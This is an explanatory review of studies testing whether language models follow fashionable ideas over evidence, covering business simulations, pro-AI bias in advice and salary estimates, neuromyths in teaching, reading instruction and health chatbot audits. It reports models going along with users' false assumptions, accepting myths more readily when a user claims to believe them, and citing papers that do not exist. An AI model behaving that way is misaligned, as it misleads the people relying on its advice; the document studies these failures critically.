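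Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the established battery, whatever the manager does. The new battery needs several years of research before customers want it, but its sales can then grow very fast. A manager who ignores it can make good profits but finishes with a weaker company, while one who spends too much on it too soon runs short of money. In this company at least, the best results usually come from a hybrid strategy of protecting the established business while making early, modest investments in the new one, provided the manager doesn't spread the money too thinly.

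Many business students know this simulation, and models may have read about it, so Allen and McDonald renamed the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the introduction. When they asked six models about the simulation by its real name, four described how to win it. None could say anything useful about it under the invented name. The models could still draw on general ideas about strategy, which Allen and McDonald wanted to test.

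They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year. On each measure the worst run counted as 0 and the best as 1:

score = (profit + revenue + final revenue from the new battery) ÷ 3

The researchers left the final-year figure out of total revenue to avoid double counting. For comparison, they used the first attempts of 249 MBA students between 2018 and 2025.

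Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the students. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini came first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trend then reversed, and GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below the students' average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 at the end of 2025. These models generally made good profits but neglected the new battery. In one run, GPT-5 wrote that it was pausing all research on the battery because of long lead times and a poor fit with the current market.

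The students are an imperfect comparison because they were taking a course on exploration and disruption, which probably led them to expect the new technology to matter, and because they worked at home unsupervised. Allen and McDonald therefore put more weight on comparisons between models.

The scoring raises a further problem, because nobody told the models which of the three results to aim for. Two of the three measures reward growth, so a manager who pursues profit will score badly even when profit is a sensible goal. Take two invented runs:

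| Run | Profit | Revenue | New battery | Equal weights | Profit counts for 60%, the others 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the established business | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Invests in both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Allen and McDonald tested whether the models had done poorly only because they took profit to be the goal. When the prompt stressed the new technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the lighter models had with the ordinary prompt. Under the new prompt, the lighter models overspent on the new battery, and the simulation dismissed them early for losing money. A misunderstanding about the goal therefore explains only part of the weak results.

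The simulation also cannot show what works in real companies, because its market behaves as one theory predicts. Clayton Christensen, who helped design the simulation, became famous for the theory that established firms fail by neglecting disruptive technologies. A manager who believes this theory therefore has an advantage. GPT-5's caution is more surprising if models follow praise, because it passed over the option favoured by disruption theory, one of the most praised ideas in management.

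### Why advice and conduct may differ

In the trendslop study, models almost always recommended the long term over the short term, and ChatGPT preferred exploration to exploitation. In the battery company study, GPT-5 protected this year's profits and stopped work on the new product. Some of the contrast may come from the studies' use of different prompts and probably different model versions. There are also good reasons to expect a model's conduct to differ from its advice.

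One difference is the wording. A question that offers "long-term" and "short-term" performance names two ideas with very different reputations. In the simulation, the model received sales figures, customer preferences and market news, and it answered with an explanation and 14 numbers, none of which had a fashionable name. Reputation may affect a model's choices mainly when the question evokes it, much as a request for reviews can evoke their findings.

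Consequences also matter, since a chatbot faces none for recommending exploration. In the simulation, research on the new battery reduced profits at once, and three years of losses ended the run. Each prompt asked for decisions about the upcoming year, which may have encouraged the models to judge each year separately. Caution could even have been wise for a model that timed its investments badly, since the lighter models lost their jobs when a prompt pushed them towards the new technology.

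People also say one thing and do another when they praise innovation in public and cut the research budget in private. Testing what a model recommends therefore can't replace testing what it does, or vice versa. The first test is relevant to a manager who asks a chatbot for a strategy, and the second to a firm that lets a model allocate money. Researchers could compare the two directly and fairly easily by describing the battery company to a model, asking whether to invest in the new product, and then having the same model run the company.

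*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found models cautious when they had to act. It asked five models, most of them small, to move money between a company's divisions after reading conflicting advice from four executives. When the situation was ambiguous, the models tended to change little. All five scored lowest, at 58 to 70, on matching the boldness of their plans to the circumstances. They scored 79 to 93 on producing a plan that obeyed the rules. Each model tried each of the 13 cases only once, so the scores are weak evidence of differences between the models.

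The case for boldness in that test comes partly from consultants, who help set management fashions. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that companies that moved more than half of their capital spending between divisions over a decade created much more value than less active ones. That result is observational, and successful companies may have had more good opportunities to move money to. A model that scores badly for timidity has given advice that conflicts with a popular view among consultants, which may or may not be correct.

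Models can also make poor business decisions where no option has a reputation at all. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, used a classic problem in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand. If unsold items are worthless, the most profitable order is the one at which:

probability that demand does not exceed the order = (price − cost) ÷ price

The profit on an item that costs $3 and sells for $12 is 0.75 of its price. If unsold items are worthless and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, the seller should order 75 to maximize expected profit. If the item costs $9 instead, the seller should order 25. People typically order too few of the first item and too many of the second, and they chase demand by ordering more after a busy day. The models also ordered too few of the first and too many of the second, and they chased demand considerably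 more than people did.

Praise for an option does not explain why the models order 60 when 75 is better, since no business magazine recommends doing so. The models may have learned this error from human decisions described in their training text, or they may have their own difficulty with the problem.

### Models that recommend artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is itself a very clear example of a fashionable option in career and investment advice. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for the five best options in investment, study, careers and startups. They wrote five questions on each subject and worded each one five ways, for 100 prompts in all. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, so these results are more current than those on strategy.

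AI appeared in 75% of the lists. When it appeared, it was usually first, with an average position of 1.23. It was in nearly every list about study or startups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investment. Depending on the model, AI appeared in 57% to 86% of lists.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this result "prominence" rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The wording of the prompts may also have raised the figures. Every prompt asked for the top, best or most promising options at present, as in "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?", and they cite concurrent work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. Asking for the leading sectors right now is partly asking what is prominent, and AI would be a correct answer to that. Someone who asks what to study, and mentions disliking programming and wanting to stay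 in a small town, is asking for advice that fits those preferences, but the prompts contained no such details.

A second objection is that demand for AI skills may have grown so much that a sensible adviser would also have put AI first. To address this, Trabelsi and colleagues had the models estimate salaries, which could be checked against real figures. They used 2,004 US job records from applications that employers file with the Department of Labor, half with AI-related titles and half without. They matched the two groups by year, occupation, state, industry, full-time status and wage level.

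The models' estimates were 11.0% too high on average for AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others. All 11 models overestimated the AI jobs by more. In a further test on 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers swapped the titles and left the remaining details alone:

| Comparison | Difference in favour of AI |
|---|---|
| Wages in the records, AI job against its match | 2.7% |
| Models' estimates, AI title against the other title for the same job | 10.2% |
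| Excess of the estimated difference over the recorded one | 7.3% |

Going by the records, the AI counterpart of a $100,000 job would pay about $2,700 more, but the models added about $10,200 when given the AI title. Because only the title changed, it must have caused the increase. The trendslop study lacks this kind of controlled comparison. However, the new title may also suggest a more senior or more specialised job, so the mention of AI may not account for the whole increase.

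The size of the models' error is less certain because the records used here give the *prevailing wage*, a standard rate for an occupation in an area, which can be lower than what the employer pays. Trabelsi and colleagues matched the jobs by occupation, state and wage level, so the prevailing wage had little room to differ between the two groups. If firms pay AI specialists well above the standard rate, the true premium is larger than 2.7%, and the models' estimates may be closer to real salaries than the comparison suggests. Repeating the analysis with the salaries that employers offered would show whether this is the case.

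A final experiment concerned education. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a programme had awarded in a year, for 304 annual records of AI programmes and 304 of similar programmes in fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. The measure of error was:

error = ln[(1 + estimate) ÷ (1 + actual number)]

Adding 1 to both the estimate and the actual number keeps the logarithm defined for programmes that awarded nothing, which made up 209 of the 608 records. An estimate of 8 for a programme that awarded 5 gives ln(9 ÷ 6), an overestimate of 50% on this scale. The models overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than the others, with a 95% interval from 13% to 46%. All the programmes were in computing, so general enthusiasm for technology cannot explain the difference.

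Many AI programmes are new and may have students but no graduates yet. A model that didn't account for this would overestimate AI programmes even if it had no particular bias in their favour. When Trabelsi and colleagues kept only programmes with a record from the previous year, the difference fell to 15%, which suggests that newness explains some of it but not all.

The models' salary and education estimates exceeded the recorded figures, which weakens the defence that the models simply recognise AI's real value. The results don't show that studying AI was bad advice, because a career can be a good choice even if it pays 7% less than a model predicts, and the number of graduates is weak evidence of whether a degree is worth having. The researchers also didn't measure how much the training text praises AI. They suggest enthusiastic public discussion as one cause, but also mention that developers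 instruct models to act as AI assistants, which might make AI more salient to them. An earlier version of the study, from January 2026, covered 17 models and also probed some models' internal representations. The revised version omits the probe, so its evidence is now limited to what the models recommend and estimate.

### Personnel practices

Strategy and careers lack an agreed list of what works, but personnel management has something closer to one. Rynes, Colbert and Brown (2002), in *HR Professionals' beliefs about effective human resource practices*, surveyed human resources (HR) professionals on a range of research findings and received 959 replies. The respondents' beliefs differed most from the research on how to select employees, where they had far less faith in intelligence and personality tests as predictors of performance than the research supported.

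The only test of a model on these findings seems to be a May 2023 blog post, *GPT-4's performance in the knowledge test of evidence-based HRM practices* (Stehlík, 2023). Stehlík gave GPT-4 the survey's 35 true-or-false statements, and GPT-4 answered 29 correctly (83%). The professionals in the original survey averaged 57%, and more than 140 LinkedIn users who later took the test for Stehlík averaged 55%, barely better than guessing.

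GPT-4 clearly did better than most practitioners at judging statements about this research. Even with only 35 statements, the 95% interval for its score is about 67% to 92%. Stehlík found that GPT-4 sometimes reached the right answer through wrong facts or poor reasoning, and did not check whether it would give the same answers again.

Comparing GPT-4's score with the professionals' average of 57% gives limited evidence about whether it follows praise, because a model that always repeated the majority's opinion could score much higher than the average professional. If 60% of professionals had been right about each of the 35 statements, their average would be 60%, but that model would get all 35 right. GPT-4's answers to the statements that most professionals got wrong would be better evidence. Stehlík lists GPT-4's answer to each statement but not how the professionals did on each one, so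 at least some of GPT-4's correct answers could have come from following common opinion.

The prompt also included an instruction to take existing scientific evidence into account. The result therefore measures GPT-4's recall of research when prompted for it, but a manager who asks how to choose between applicants may not mention research.

The answers used to score models may need updating. Researchers rate a selection method by its *validity coefficient*, the correlation between applicants' results and their later performance at work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions against treating older coefficients as fixed because of recent corrections to the research. Stehlík likewise warns that new evidence may contradict some of the original answers. A current model that answers from the newer research could therefore lose marks.

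If its answer key were updated, the survey could supply the discordant pairs that tests of business advice have lacked. A researcher would keep the statements that most professionals get wrong and rewrite each as a request for advice, such as how to choose between two applicants for an accounting job. Only half of the prompts would mention research. If a model recommended the better-supported method only when the prompt mentioned research, a lack of information about the evidence could not explain its other answers.

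## Teaching advice and myths about the brain

Teachers, like personnel managers, often hold beliefs that conflict with research on their own work. Some of these are *neuromyths*, common false beliefs about the brain and learning, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. Researchers have long surveyed teachers with lists of neuromyths, and several have now given such lists to language models. The most widely held neuromyth is also a teaching method, so a model can recommend it even when a teacher hasn't asked whether it is true.

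### Learning styles in research and in teacher training

According to the theory of learning styles, people learn better when teaching matches their preferred way of taking in information, usually visual, auditory or kinaesthetic (through movement and touch). Suppose pupils who prefer pictures score 70 on a test after a lesson built on diagrams and 60 after a spoken lesson. If the theory is right, pupils who prefer listening should score higher after the spoken lesson. If they also score 70 with diagrams and 60 with speech, diagrams work better for both groups, and sorting pupils by learning style does not help.

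Experiments have not supported the theory. *The Stubborn Myth of “Learning Styles”* (Furey, 2020, Education Next) reports that research reviews since the 1970s have found little or no evidence for it, and that no one had shown it works even when offered a $5,000 prize. People have preferences and differ in ability, but neither fact implies that matching teaching to their learning style helps them learn.

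Teachers may nevertheless see lessons improve when they adopt learning styles theory. In *The Top 5 Myths Elementary Teachers Believe About the Science of Learning* (Sparks, 2025), the learning researcher Kristin Simmers explains that a teacher who used only worksheets and now adds videos and hands-on activities may get better results from the whole class. The teacher would then be sincere in praising learning styles for a real improvement, but mistaken about its cause.

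Belief in learning styles is very common. *Belief in neuromyths among primary school teachers* (Adiguzel, Potvin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,257 teachers in 11 countries, and over 90% agreed with the theory. The teachers had picked up their neuromyths mainly from training programmes, professional seminars and their own experience, and much less from the media. *The Persistence of Neuromyths in the Educational Settings* (Torrijos-Muelas, González-Víllora and Bodoque-Osma, 2021) reviewed surveys of 13,767 people in education, and 91% of the studies listed learning styles among the most common neuromyths. Training in education or neuroscience reduces belief in neuromyths generally, but *Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017) found that about half or more of respondents accepted learning styles whatever their training.

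Teacher-training texts help explain this. In 2020 Furey examined the 34 US states whose licensing exams test knowledge of teaching methods. In 29 of them, official study materials mentioned learning styles, and nearly all of these materials recommended adapting lessons to them. Furey also cites a 2016 study by the National Council on Teacher Quality, in which 59% of textbooks advised teachers to take learning styles into account. The same share did not mention the six teaching methods that the US Institute of Education Sciences had identified as most effective. In these textbooks, adapting lessons to learning styles forms a discordant pair with each of the six methods. Counts that cover both a popular option and its better-supported alternatives, as these do, are rare.

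However, textbooks on educational psychology tend to point out the lack of evidence for the theory, as do the many articles that debunk neuromyths. If a model is trained on both supportive and critical writing, its answer may depend on which kind the question resembles.

Some academic papers still recommend learning styles. In *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models*, Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda (2026) state that aligning teaching with students' styles improves outcomes, then acknowledge the criticism that the evidence is weak. They followed a recognised standard for systematic reviews and included 41 studies, but a study qualified only if it combined generative AI with an established learning style model, which researchers who reject learning styles seldom do. If training leads a language model to favour claims from systematic reviews, this review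 could therefore make it more likely to endorse the theory. Some of the review's practical advice is less objectionable, since a teacher can offer the same material in several formats without sorting students into types.

Software that matches lessons to styles also has to identify each student's style. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues* (Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could do this from 153 students' conversations with a chatbot. On a questionnaire, 114 of the students had scored as "sensing" and 39 as "intuitive". After seeing 60 labelled examples, GPT-4o correctly identified 112 of the sensing students and none of the intuitive ones. Its accuracy was 73%, slightly below the 74.5% it would have reached by labelling every student sensing.

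### Myths as statements and as assumptions

In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek (V3) and Gemini (2.0) on 20 neuromyths. They presented each myth in four ways. The first was a plain statement, which the model had to label correct, incorrect or unknown. The second was a teacher's question that took the myth for granted, such as a request for resources to raise the achievement of "my visual learners". The third added a request to base the answer on scientific evidence, and the fourth added a request to correct unsupported assumptions.

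Two raters each gave every version to every model seven times, using a new chat each time, so each model produced 14 answers per version. An answer to a teacher's question counted as an error if it did not point out the misconception. The raters agreed almost perfectly.

| How the myth appeared | ChatGPT errors | DeepSeek errors | Gemini errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a statement to judge | 27% | 26% | 26% |
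| Assumed in a teacher's question | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| Same question, with a request for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| Same question, with a request to correct unsupported assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

Surveys of teachers and other educators usually find error rates of 40% to 60% on statements like these, so the models did clearly better than most of the people surveyed. Some of their errors were concentrated on particular statements. For example, all three models consistently accepted the claim that motor coordination exercises improve literacy. A single statement out of 20 can account for up to 5 percentage points of a model's error rate.

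When a teacher's question assumed a myth, the models failed to challenge it more than half the time. Richter and colleagues had no human results for these questions, so nobody knows whether another teacher would have done better. Some of the failures would do little harm. For example, one question asked which foods to ban so that sugar would not make pupils inattentive, and following the advice might just lead pupils to eat more healthily.

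Asking for evidence reduced Gemini's errors by 15 points, ChatGPT's by 9 and DeepSeek's by only 2. The reductions may be limited because such a request doesn't challenge the assumption behind the question. A model can search for the best-supported resources for visual learners without checking whether visual learners, in the theory's sense, exist.

The request to correct assumptions worked much better, but its exact effect is unclear. *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* (Moeller and Spitzer, 2025), a summary by two of the researchers, describes the fourth version as also including the request for evidence, but an example in the original paper contains only the request for corrections. Every teacher's question in the study also rested on a false assumption, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore cannot show whether this prompt also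 makes models reject sound assumptions.

### Whether the user or the literature is responsible

The teacher supplied the myth in these questions, so the errors may reflect sycophancy, which training can encourage, rather than the myth's reputation in the training text. The text could also contribute, because most people who write about resources for visual learners presumably accept the theory of learning styles, and a model trained on their writing would list resources too. A true-or-false question about learning styles looks more like the articles that debunk them.

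Richter and colleagues ran a second set of questions that helps to separate these explanations. They took 16 true statements about the brain and wrote teachers' questions that assumed the opposite. One question was which cognitive tasks suit girls "because of their larger brain size", although boys have larger brains on average. Presumably few writers have praised that idea, yet the models left the reversed facts unchallenged in 58% to 70% of answers, compared with 51% to 66% for the myths. If popularity were the main cause, the models should have challenged the reversed facts considerably more often than the myths.

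The comparison is imperfect because some of the reversed facts are popular beliefs too, such as the idea that creative work uses only the right side of the brain. A better analysis would treat each false assumption separately and check whether models more often miss the ones that more teachers believe. For many of the myths, surveys have already measured the share of teachers who believe them.

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular psychology myths were true, and varied the opinion the user expressed in the prompt. When the user expressed no opinion, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. People in an earlier study had accepted 51% to 63%. The models generally accepted the most myths when the user claimed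 to truly believe them, and the fewest when the user was sceptical.

The low rates on neutral questions are evidence against a crude version of the argument, in which a model repeats whatever most people believe. But all 50 statements were false, so a model could do well by distrusting anything that sounded like folk wisdom. The myths also came from a well-known book that debunks them. Its readers and reviewers have written about these ideas as myths, so in that writing the views they approve of match the evidence.

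A more recent test is less favourable to the models. *Determining the Educational Neuroscience Literacy of Generative AI* (Saygıner, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini on 41 statements in English and Turkish. The models did well on facts about the brain but only moderately on neuromyths, and they tended to accept popular beliefs as accurate. Their accuracy also depended on the language used. The evidence about the brain is the same in both languages, so the difference must come from something else, such as what people write in each language or how well the models process Turkish.

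### Lesson plans that do not mention the myth

A cleaner test would be to ask a model for a lesson plan without mentioning learning styles, and count how often its answers include them. The Learning Counsel's *Four Learning Myths* warns that AI may still suggest activities based on learning styles when a teacher asks for differentiated lessons (lessons adapted to different pupils). That is an opinion, and no published study appears to have measured how often this happens.

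For *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write lesson plans for the 53 content standards of a Massachusetts civics course, which produced 310 plans with 2,230 activities. In *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, an article republished by the Gettysburg Connection, they object that the plans follow a traditional model of schooling, which can help students memorise basic facts but often fails to engage them.

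That complaint suggests models' teaching advice may follow what is common more than what is praised. Educators often praise active, student-led lessons, but conventional plans are probably far more common in the text that models learn from. The complaint is also about style. Students may learn as much from a traditional lesson as from a lively one, and only a comparison of what they learned could settle that.

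Researchers could use the same plans to look for learning styles, provided they scored the activities carefully. A lesson with a video, a discussion and a model-building task uses several formats but does not depend on the theory. A lesson that gives the video to "visual learners" and the building task to "kinaesthetic learners" does. They could then compare three prompts:

| Request | What it would reveal |
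|---|---|
| A lesson plan on fractions | Whether the model introduces learning styles unprompted |
| A plan on fractions for pupils who differ | Whether a legitimate aim evokes the popular method |
| A plan on fractions for visual learners | How far the model goes along with the user |

The second request may be the most informative. Some licensing materials list learning styles alongside prior knowledge and skill level as grounds for adapting a lesson, so a model could easily have learned to mention them together. If learning styles appeared often in answers to the first two requests, the user's beliefs could not be the cause. Researchers would still need to show that praise in the training text was the cause. They should also use current models, since those that Richter and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before.

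### Advice on early reading

Teachers have disagreed for decades about how to teach reading. *Whole language* teaching relies on children learning to read from exposure to books. *Structured literacy* teaches letter sounds, word parts and grammar explicitly. *Balanced literacy* combines reading real books with some teaching of skills. Harvard Magazine calls it simplistic to frame the current debate as a battle between balanced literacy and phonics, the teaching of letter sounds.

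Furey argues that balanced literacy remains popular even though ample research supports more systematic teaching. Gierka and Odegard (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Literacy Education*, likewise recommend direct, explicit instruction when children first meet a letter sound or spelling pattern, followed by practice until they can use it automatically. They also caution that few AI teaching tools have been tested in randomised trials.

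No study appears to have compared models' advice on early reading with what reviews support, but several have tested related knowledge. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, tested 119 models on 137 questions about the features of English that early reading lessons rely on. The strongest models got more than 90% right, so ignorance of English spelling is unlikely to distort their advice. Small models that could run on a phone or tablet averaged 47%. One sample question in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) requires models to name the approach to reading instruction that teaches letters, syllables and words step by step, which they can do without any knowledge of whether it works.

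The only published example of a model's advice on the subject seems to be an anecdote. In *What Does ChatGPT Say About the Science of Reading*, Bailey (2023) asked ChatGPT whether the science of reading is settled. ChatGPT answered that researchers broadly agree on the importance of phonemic awareness (hearing the separate sounds in words), phonics, fluency, vocabulary and comprehension. Both sides of the debate over reading instruction could accept that list, since they disagree mainly about how much time to give each item and how to teach it. A useful test would therefore be to ask a model how to teach a five-year-old who cannot sound out "ship".

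Models may recommend "balanced literacy" because of its name. "Balanced" sounds moderate and sensible, and models that have learned to give even-handed answers may favor a method that seems to combine two others. Neutral descriptions of the practices, such as "teaching the sound of 'sh' directly" or "encouraging the child to guess the word from a picture," would avoid this.

Reputation can influence AI systems through their developers as well as through training text. *Question Generation for Reading Comprehension Assessment* (2022) describes a system whose categories of reading skill come from balanced literacy curricula. The developers chose balanced literacy because it combined the benefits of the other two approaches and was the newest. Novelty is valued under Abrahamson's norm of progress, but it isn't evidence that an approach works. The choice probably mattered little here, because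 the system wrote questions about the meaning of stories, which depend little on letter sounds.

Public debate has been moving towards phonics, so praise and evidence may now favour the same method, which makes current models harder to test. But the shift makes reading instruction a good subject for comparing models trained before and after it. Much of the research on phonics is older than the recent debate, so a sharp rise in recommendations for phonics among later models would suggest that its reputation was responsible.

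### Using a model to argue against myths

Models can also weaken people's belief in popular myths. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 adults who believed at least one of 16 psychology myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Each participant rated every myth from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and explained why they believed the one they rated highest.

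The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups of 125. One group discussed their strongest myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds, and Claude argued against it using each person's own reasons. The second read a textbook-style passage on the same topic. The third chatted with Claude about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. These are the average ratings for participants who completed every survey:

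| Group | Before | Immediately after | After 10 days | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued with Claude about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Read a passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Chatted about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

After two months, belief was still about 20 points lower in the first group than in the third, after adjusting for each group's starting level. Ratings in the third group probably fell because Corbett and Tangen had selected each person's highest rating, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one later.

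Corbett and Tangen's study was too small to show whether the conversation's advantage over the passage lasted. They conclude that the two had similar effects after two months, because the difference was no longer statistically significant. The averages hardly support this, since the gap was about 10 points immediately after the session and 9 points two months later. After adjustment, the conversation was 8 points ahead at two months, with a 95% interval from 1 point behind to 17 points ahead. The passages also addressed the myths only indirectly, and a more direct text might have done better.

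Beliefs about myths that participants had not discussed changed no more in the first group than in the others, so a teacher whom Claude talked out of one neuromyth would probably still believe the others. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and the researchers measured beliefs, not teaching.

Claude was told to refute the myth, so the experiment shows that a model can present the evidence persuasively when told which side to take. Models can also argue for myths. Koopman and Zuccon asked their four models to write passages supporting each of the 50 myths, and had to reword the request for only eight of them. They then gave each passage back to the model as if a search had found it. The share of myths accepted rose from 22% to 65% for Llama 3.3, from 8% to 51% for Gemini and from 24% to 41% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 accepted only 4%.

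## Nutrition and health advice

Researchers can seldom be as definite about diets, whose effects may take decades to appear, as they can about the fact that people use more than 10% of their brains. Companies and enthusiasts promote many diets and supplements, so nutrition probably has many discordant pairs, but experts often disagree about which option in a pair has better evidence.

### Why the evidence on diet is disputed

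Suppose 5% of a group of adults will develop heart disease within five years, and a certain diet would reduce this to 4.5%. A randomised trial would need about 28,000 people on each diet to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of significance. Many of them would return to their old diets. If half of those assigned to the new diet abandoned it at once, the expected difference would shrink to 0.25 percentage points, and the trial would need about 116,000 people in each group. Participants also know what they are eating, and anyone who eats less of one food usually eats more of another, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a single change.

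Much of the evidence on diet is observational, meaning that researchers ask people what they eat and record who falls ill. But people who eat a much-praised food may also smoke less or earn more, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. GRADE, a widely used system for rating certainty, traditionally starts evidence from randomised trials at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low. Some nutrition researchers object that this makes almost all advice on long-term diet look poorly supported, because nobody can run the trials needed for a higher rating. Others reply that observational studies are no more reliable just because trials are impractical.

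Official bodies disagree about how much fat people should eat. Polish standards set fat at 30% to 40% of an adult's energy, while the World Health Organization's range is 15% to 30%. In *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, Dobrowolski (2026) compared chatbot-written menus with the Polish standards. Gemini's menus averaged 28%, which is too little by the Polish standards but acceptable by the WHO's.

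Reviews of the same treatment can also conflict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2025) notes that pooled analyses of glucosamine, a supplement sold for joint pain, have reached both positive and negative conclusions. A model that recommends glucosamine would appear to follow evidence if judged by one analysis and praise if judged by another. Publication bias may also make the positive conclusions too common. A test of dietary advice should therefore score the answers against each analysis and report which results change.

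### An audit of five chatbots

Scientists broadly agree on the answers to most of the questions in the best-known test of chatbots' health advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes the test, which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025 they asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts on each subject rated the answers, and called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, they judged 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic.

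Tiller and colleagues wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation. One example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) is a question about how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes that raw milk has some. Like the teachers' questions about visual learners, such prompts test both whether a model will challenge the user and what it would recommend unprompted. Neutral questions would probably have produced a lower error rate. The audit also used free versions of the chatbots, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

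The results differed greatly by topic. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives standardised scores on which lower is better:

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Vaccines | −2.57 |
| Cancer | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | 1.25 |
| Athletic performance | 3.74 |
| Nutrition | 4.35 |

*Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) reports that roughly a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic. Given the overall total, this implies that about two-thirds of the answers on the other three topics were problematic. Each topic had only ten prompts, so some of the difference may reflect how misleading the prompts were.

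The form of the question mattered too. Closed questions called for a set response, often with one correct answer, while open questions usually called for a list. The published totals imply this breakdown, with 125 answers of each kind:

| Question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 75 (60%) | 41 (33%) | 9 (7%) |
| Open | 51 (41%) | 34 (27%) | 40 (32%) |

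A longer answer has more chances to go wrong. If each item in a list independently had a 5% chance of being seriously misleading, a list of ten would contain at least one such item about 40% of the time. Open questions may also give a product's reputation more influence on the answer. Eickhoff's example, "Which supplements are best for overall health?", invites a list of the best-known products. Researchers could separate these explanations by rating each item on a list and checking whether the misleading ones are unusually popular.

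The chatbots also gave poor references for their answers. When Tiller and colleagues asked for ten scientific references, the median list was 40% complete. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, and some of the papers cited do not exist. The chatbots still answered confidently and almost never refused. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternatives to chemotherapy.

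Asker Jeukendrup, who co-wrote the audit, writes in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that nutrition and athletic performance are saturated with commercial claims and pseudoscience. That is consistent with models following praise, but the audit did not measure how much praise any treatment or food receives.

### Supplements compared with the research

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing a choice between praise and evidence. They asked whether each of the 30 best-selling dietary supplements in Japan was effective against six conditions: cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and high blood pressure. Two physicians rated the evidence for all 180 combinations, using studies compiled by Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition. The physicians judged only three combinations effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood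 pressure.

The team put the questions to Microsoft's Copilot, which combined GPT-4 with a web search and at the time had three modes. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, report what happened when they asked ChatGPT the same questions. The physicians classified every answer, and an answer counted as correct if it matched their rating of the evidence:

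| System | "Effective" | "Uncertain" | "Not effective" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 (2023) | 11% | 42% | 47% | 56% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o (2024) | 10% | 38% | 52% | 59% |
| Copilot, creative mode (2023) | 29% | 47% | 23% | 36% |
| Copilot, balanced mode (2023) | 48% | 30% | 22% | 32% |
| Copilot, precise mode (2023) | 45% | 31% | 24% | 32% |

ChatGPT endorsed only about a tenth of these popular products, which suggests that it doesn't simply repeat praise. But at least 15 of GPT-4o's 18 endorsements were wrong, since the physicians found only three effective combinations. In 46 of its 74 errors, GPT-4o called a supplement's effect uncertain when the physicians had rated it ineffective. Across both versions, 82.5% of the answers contained phrases such as "may help". A customer who already wants to buy garlic pills for weight loss could easily read such phrases as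 encouragement.

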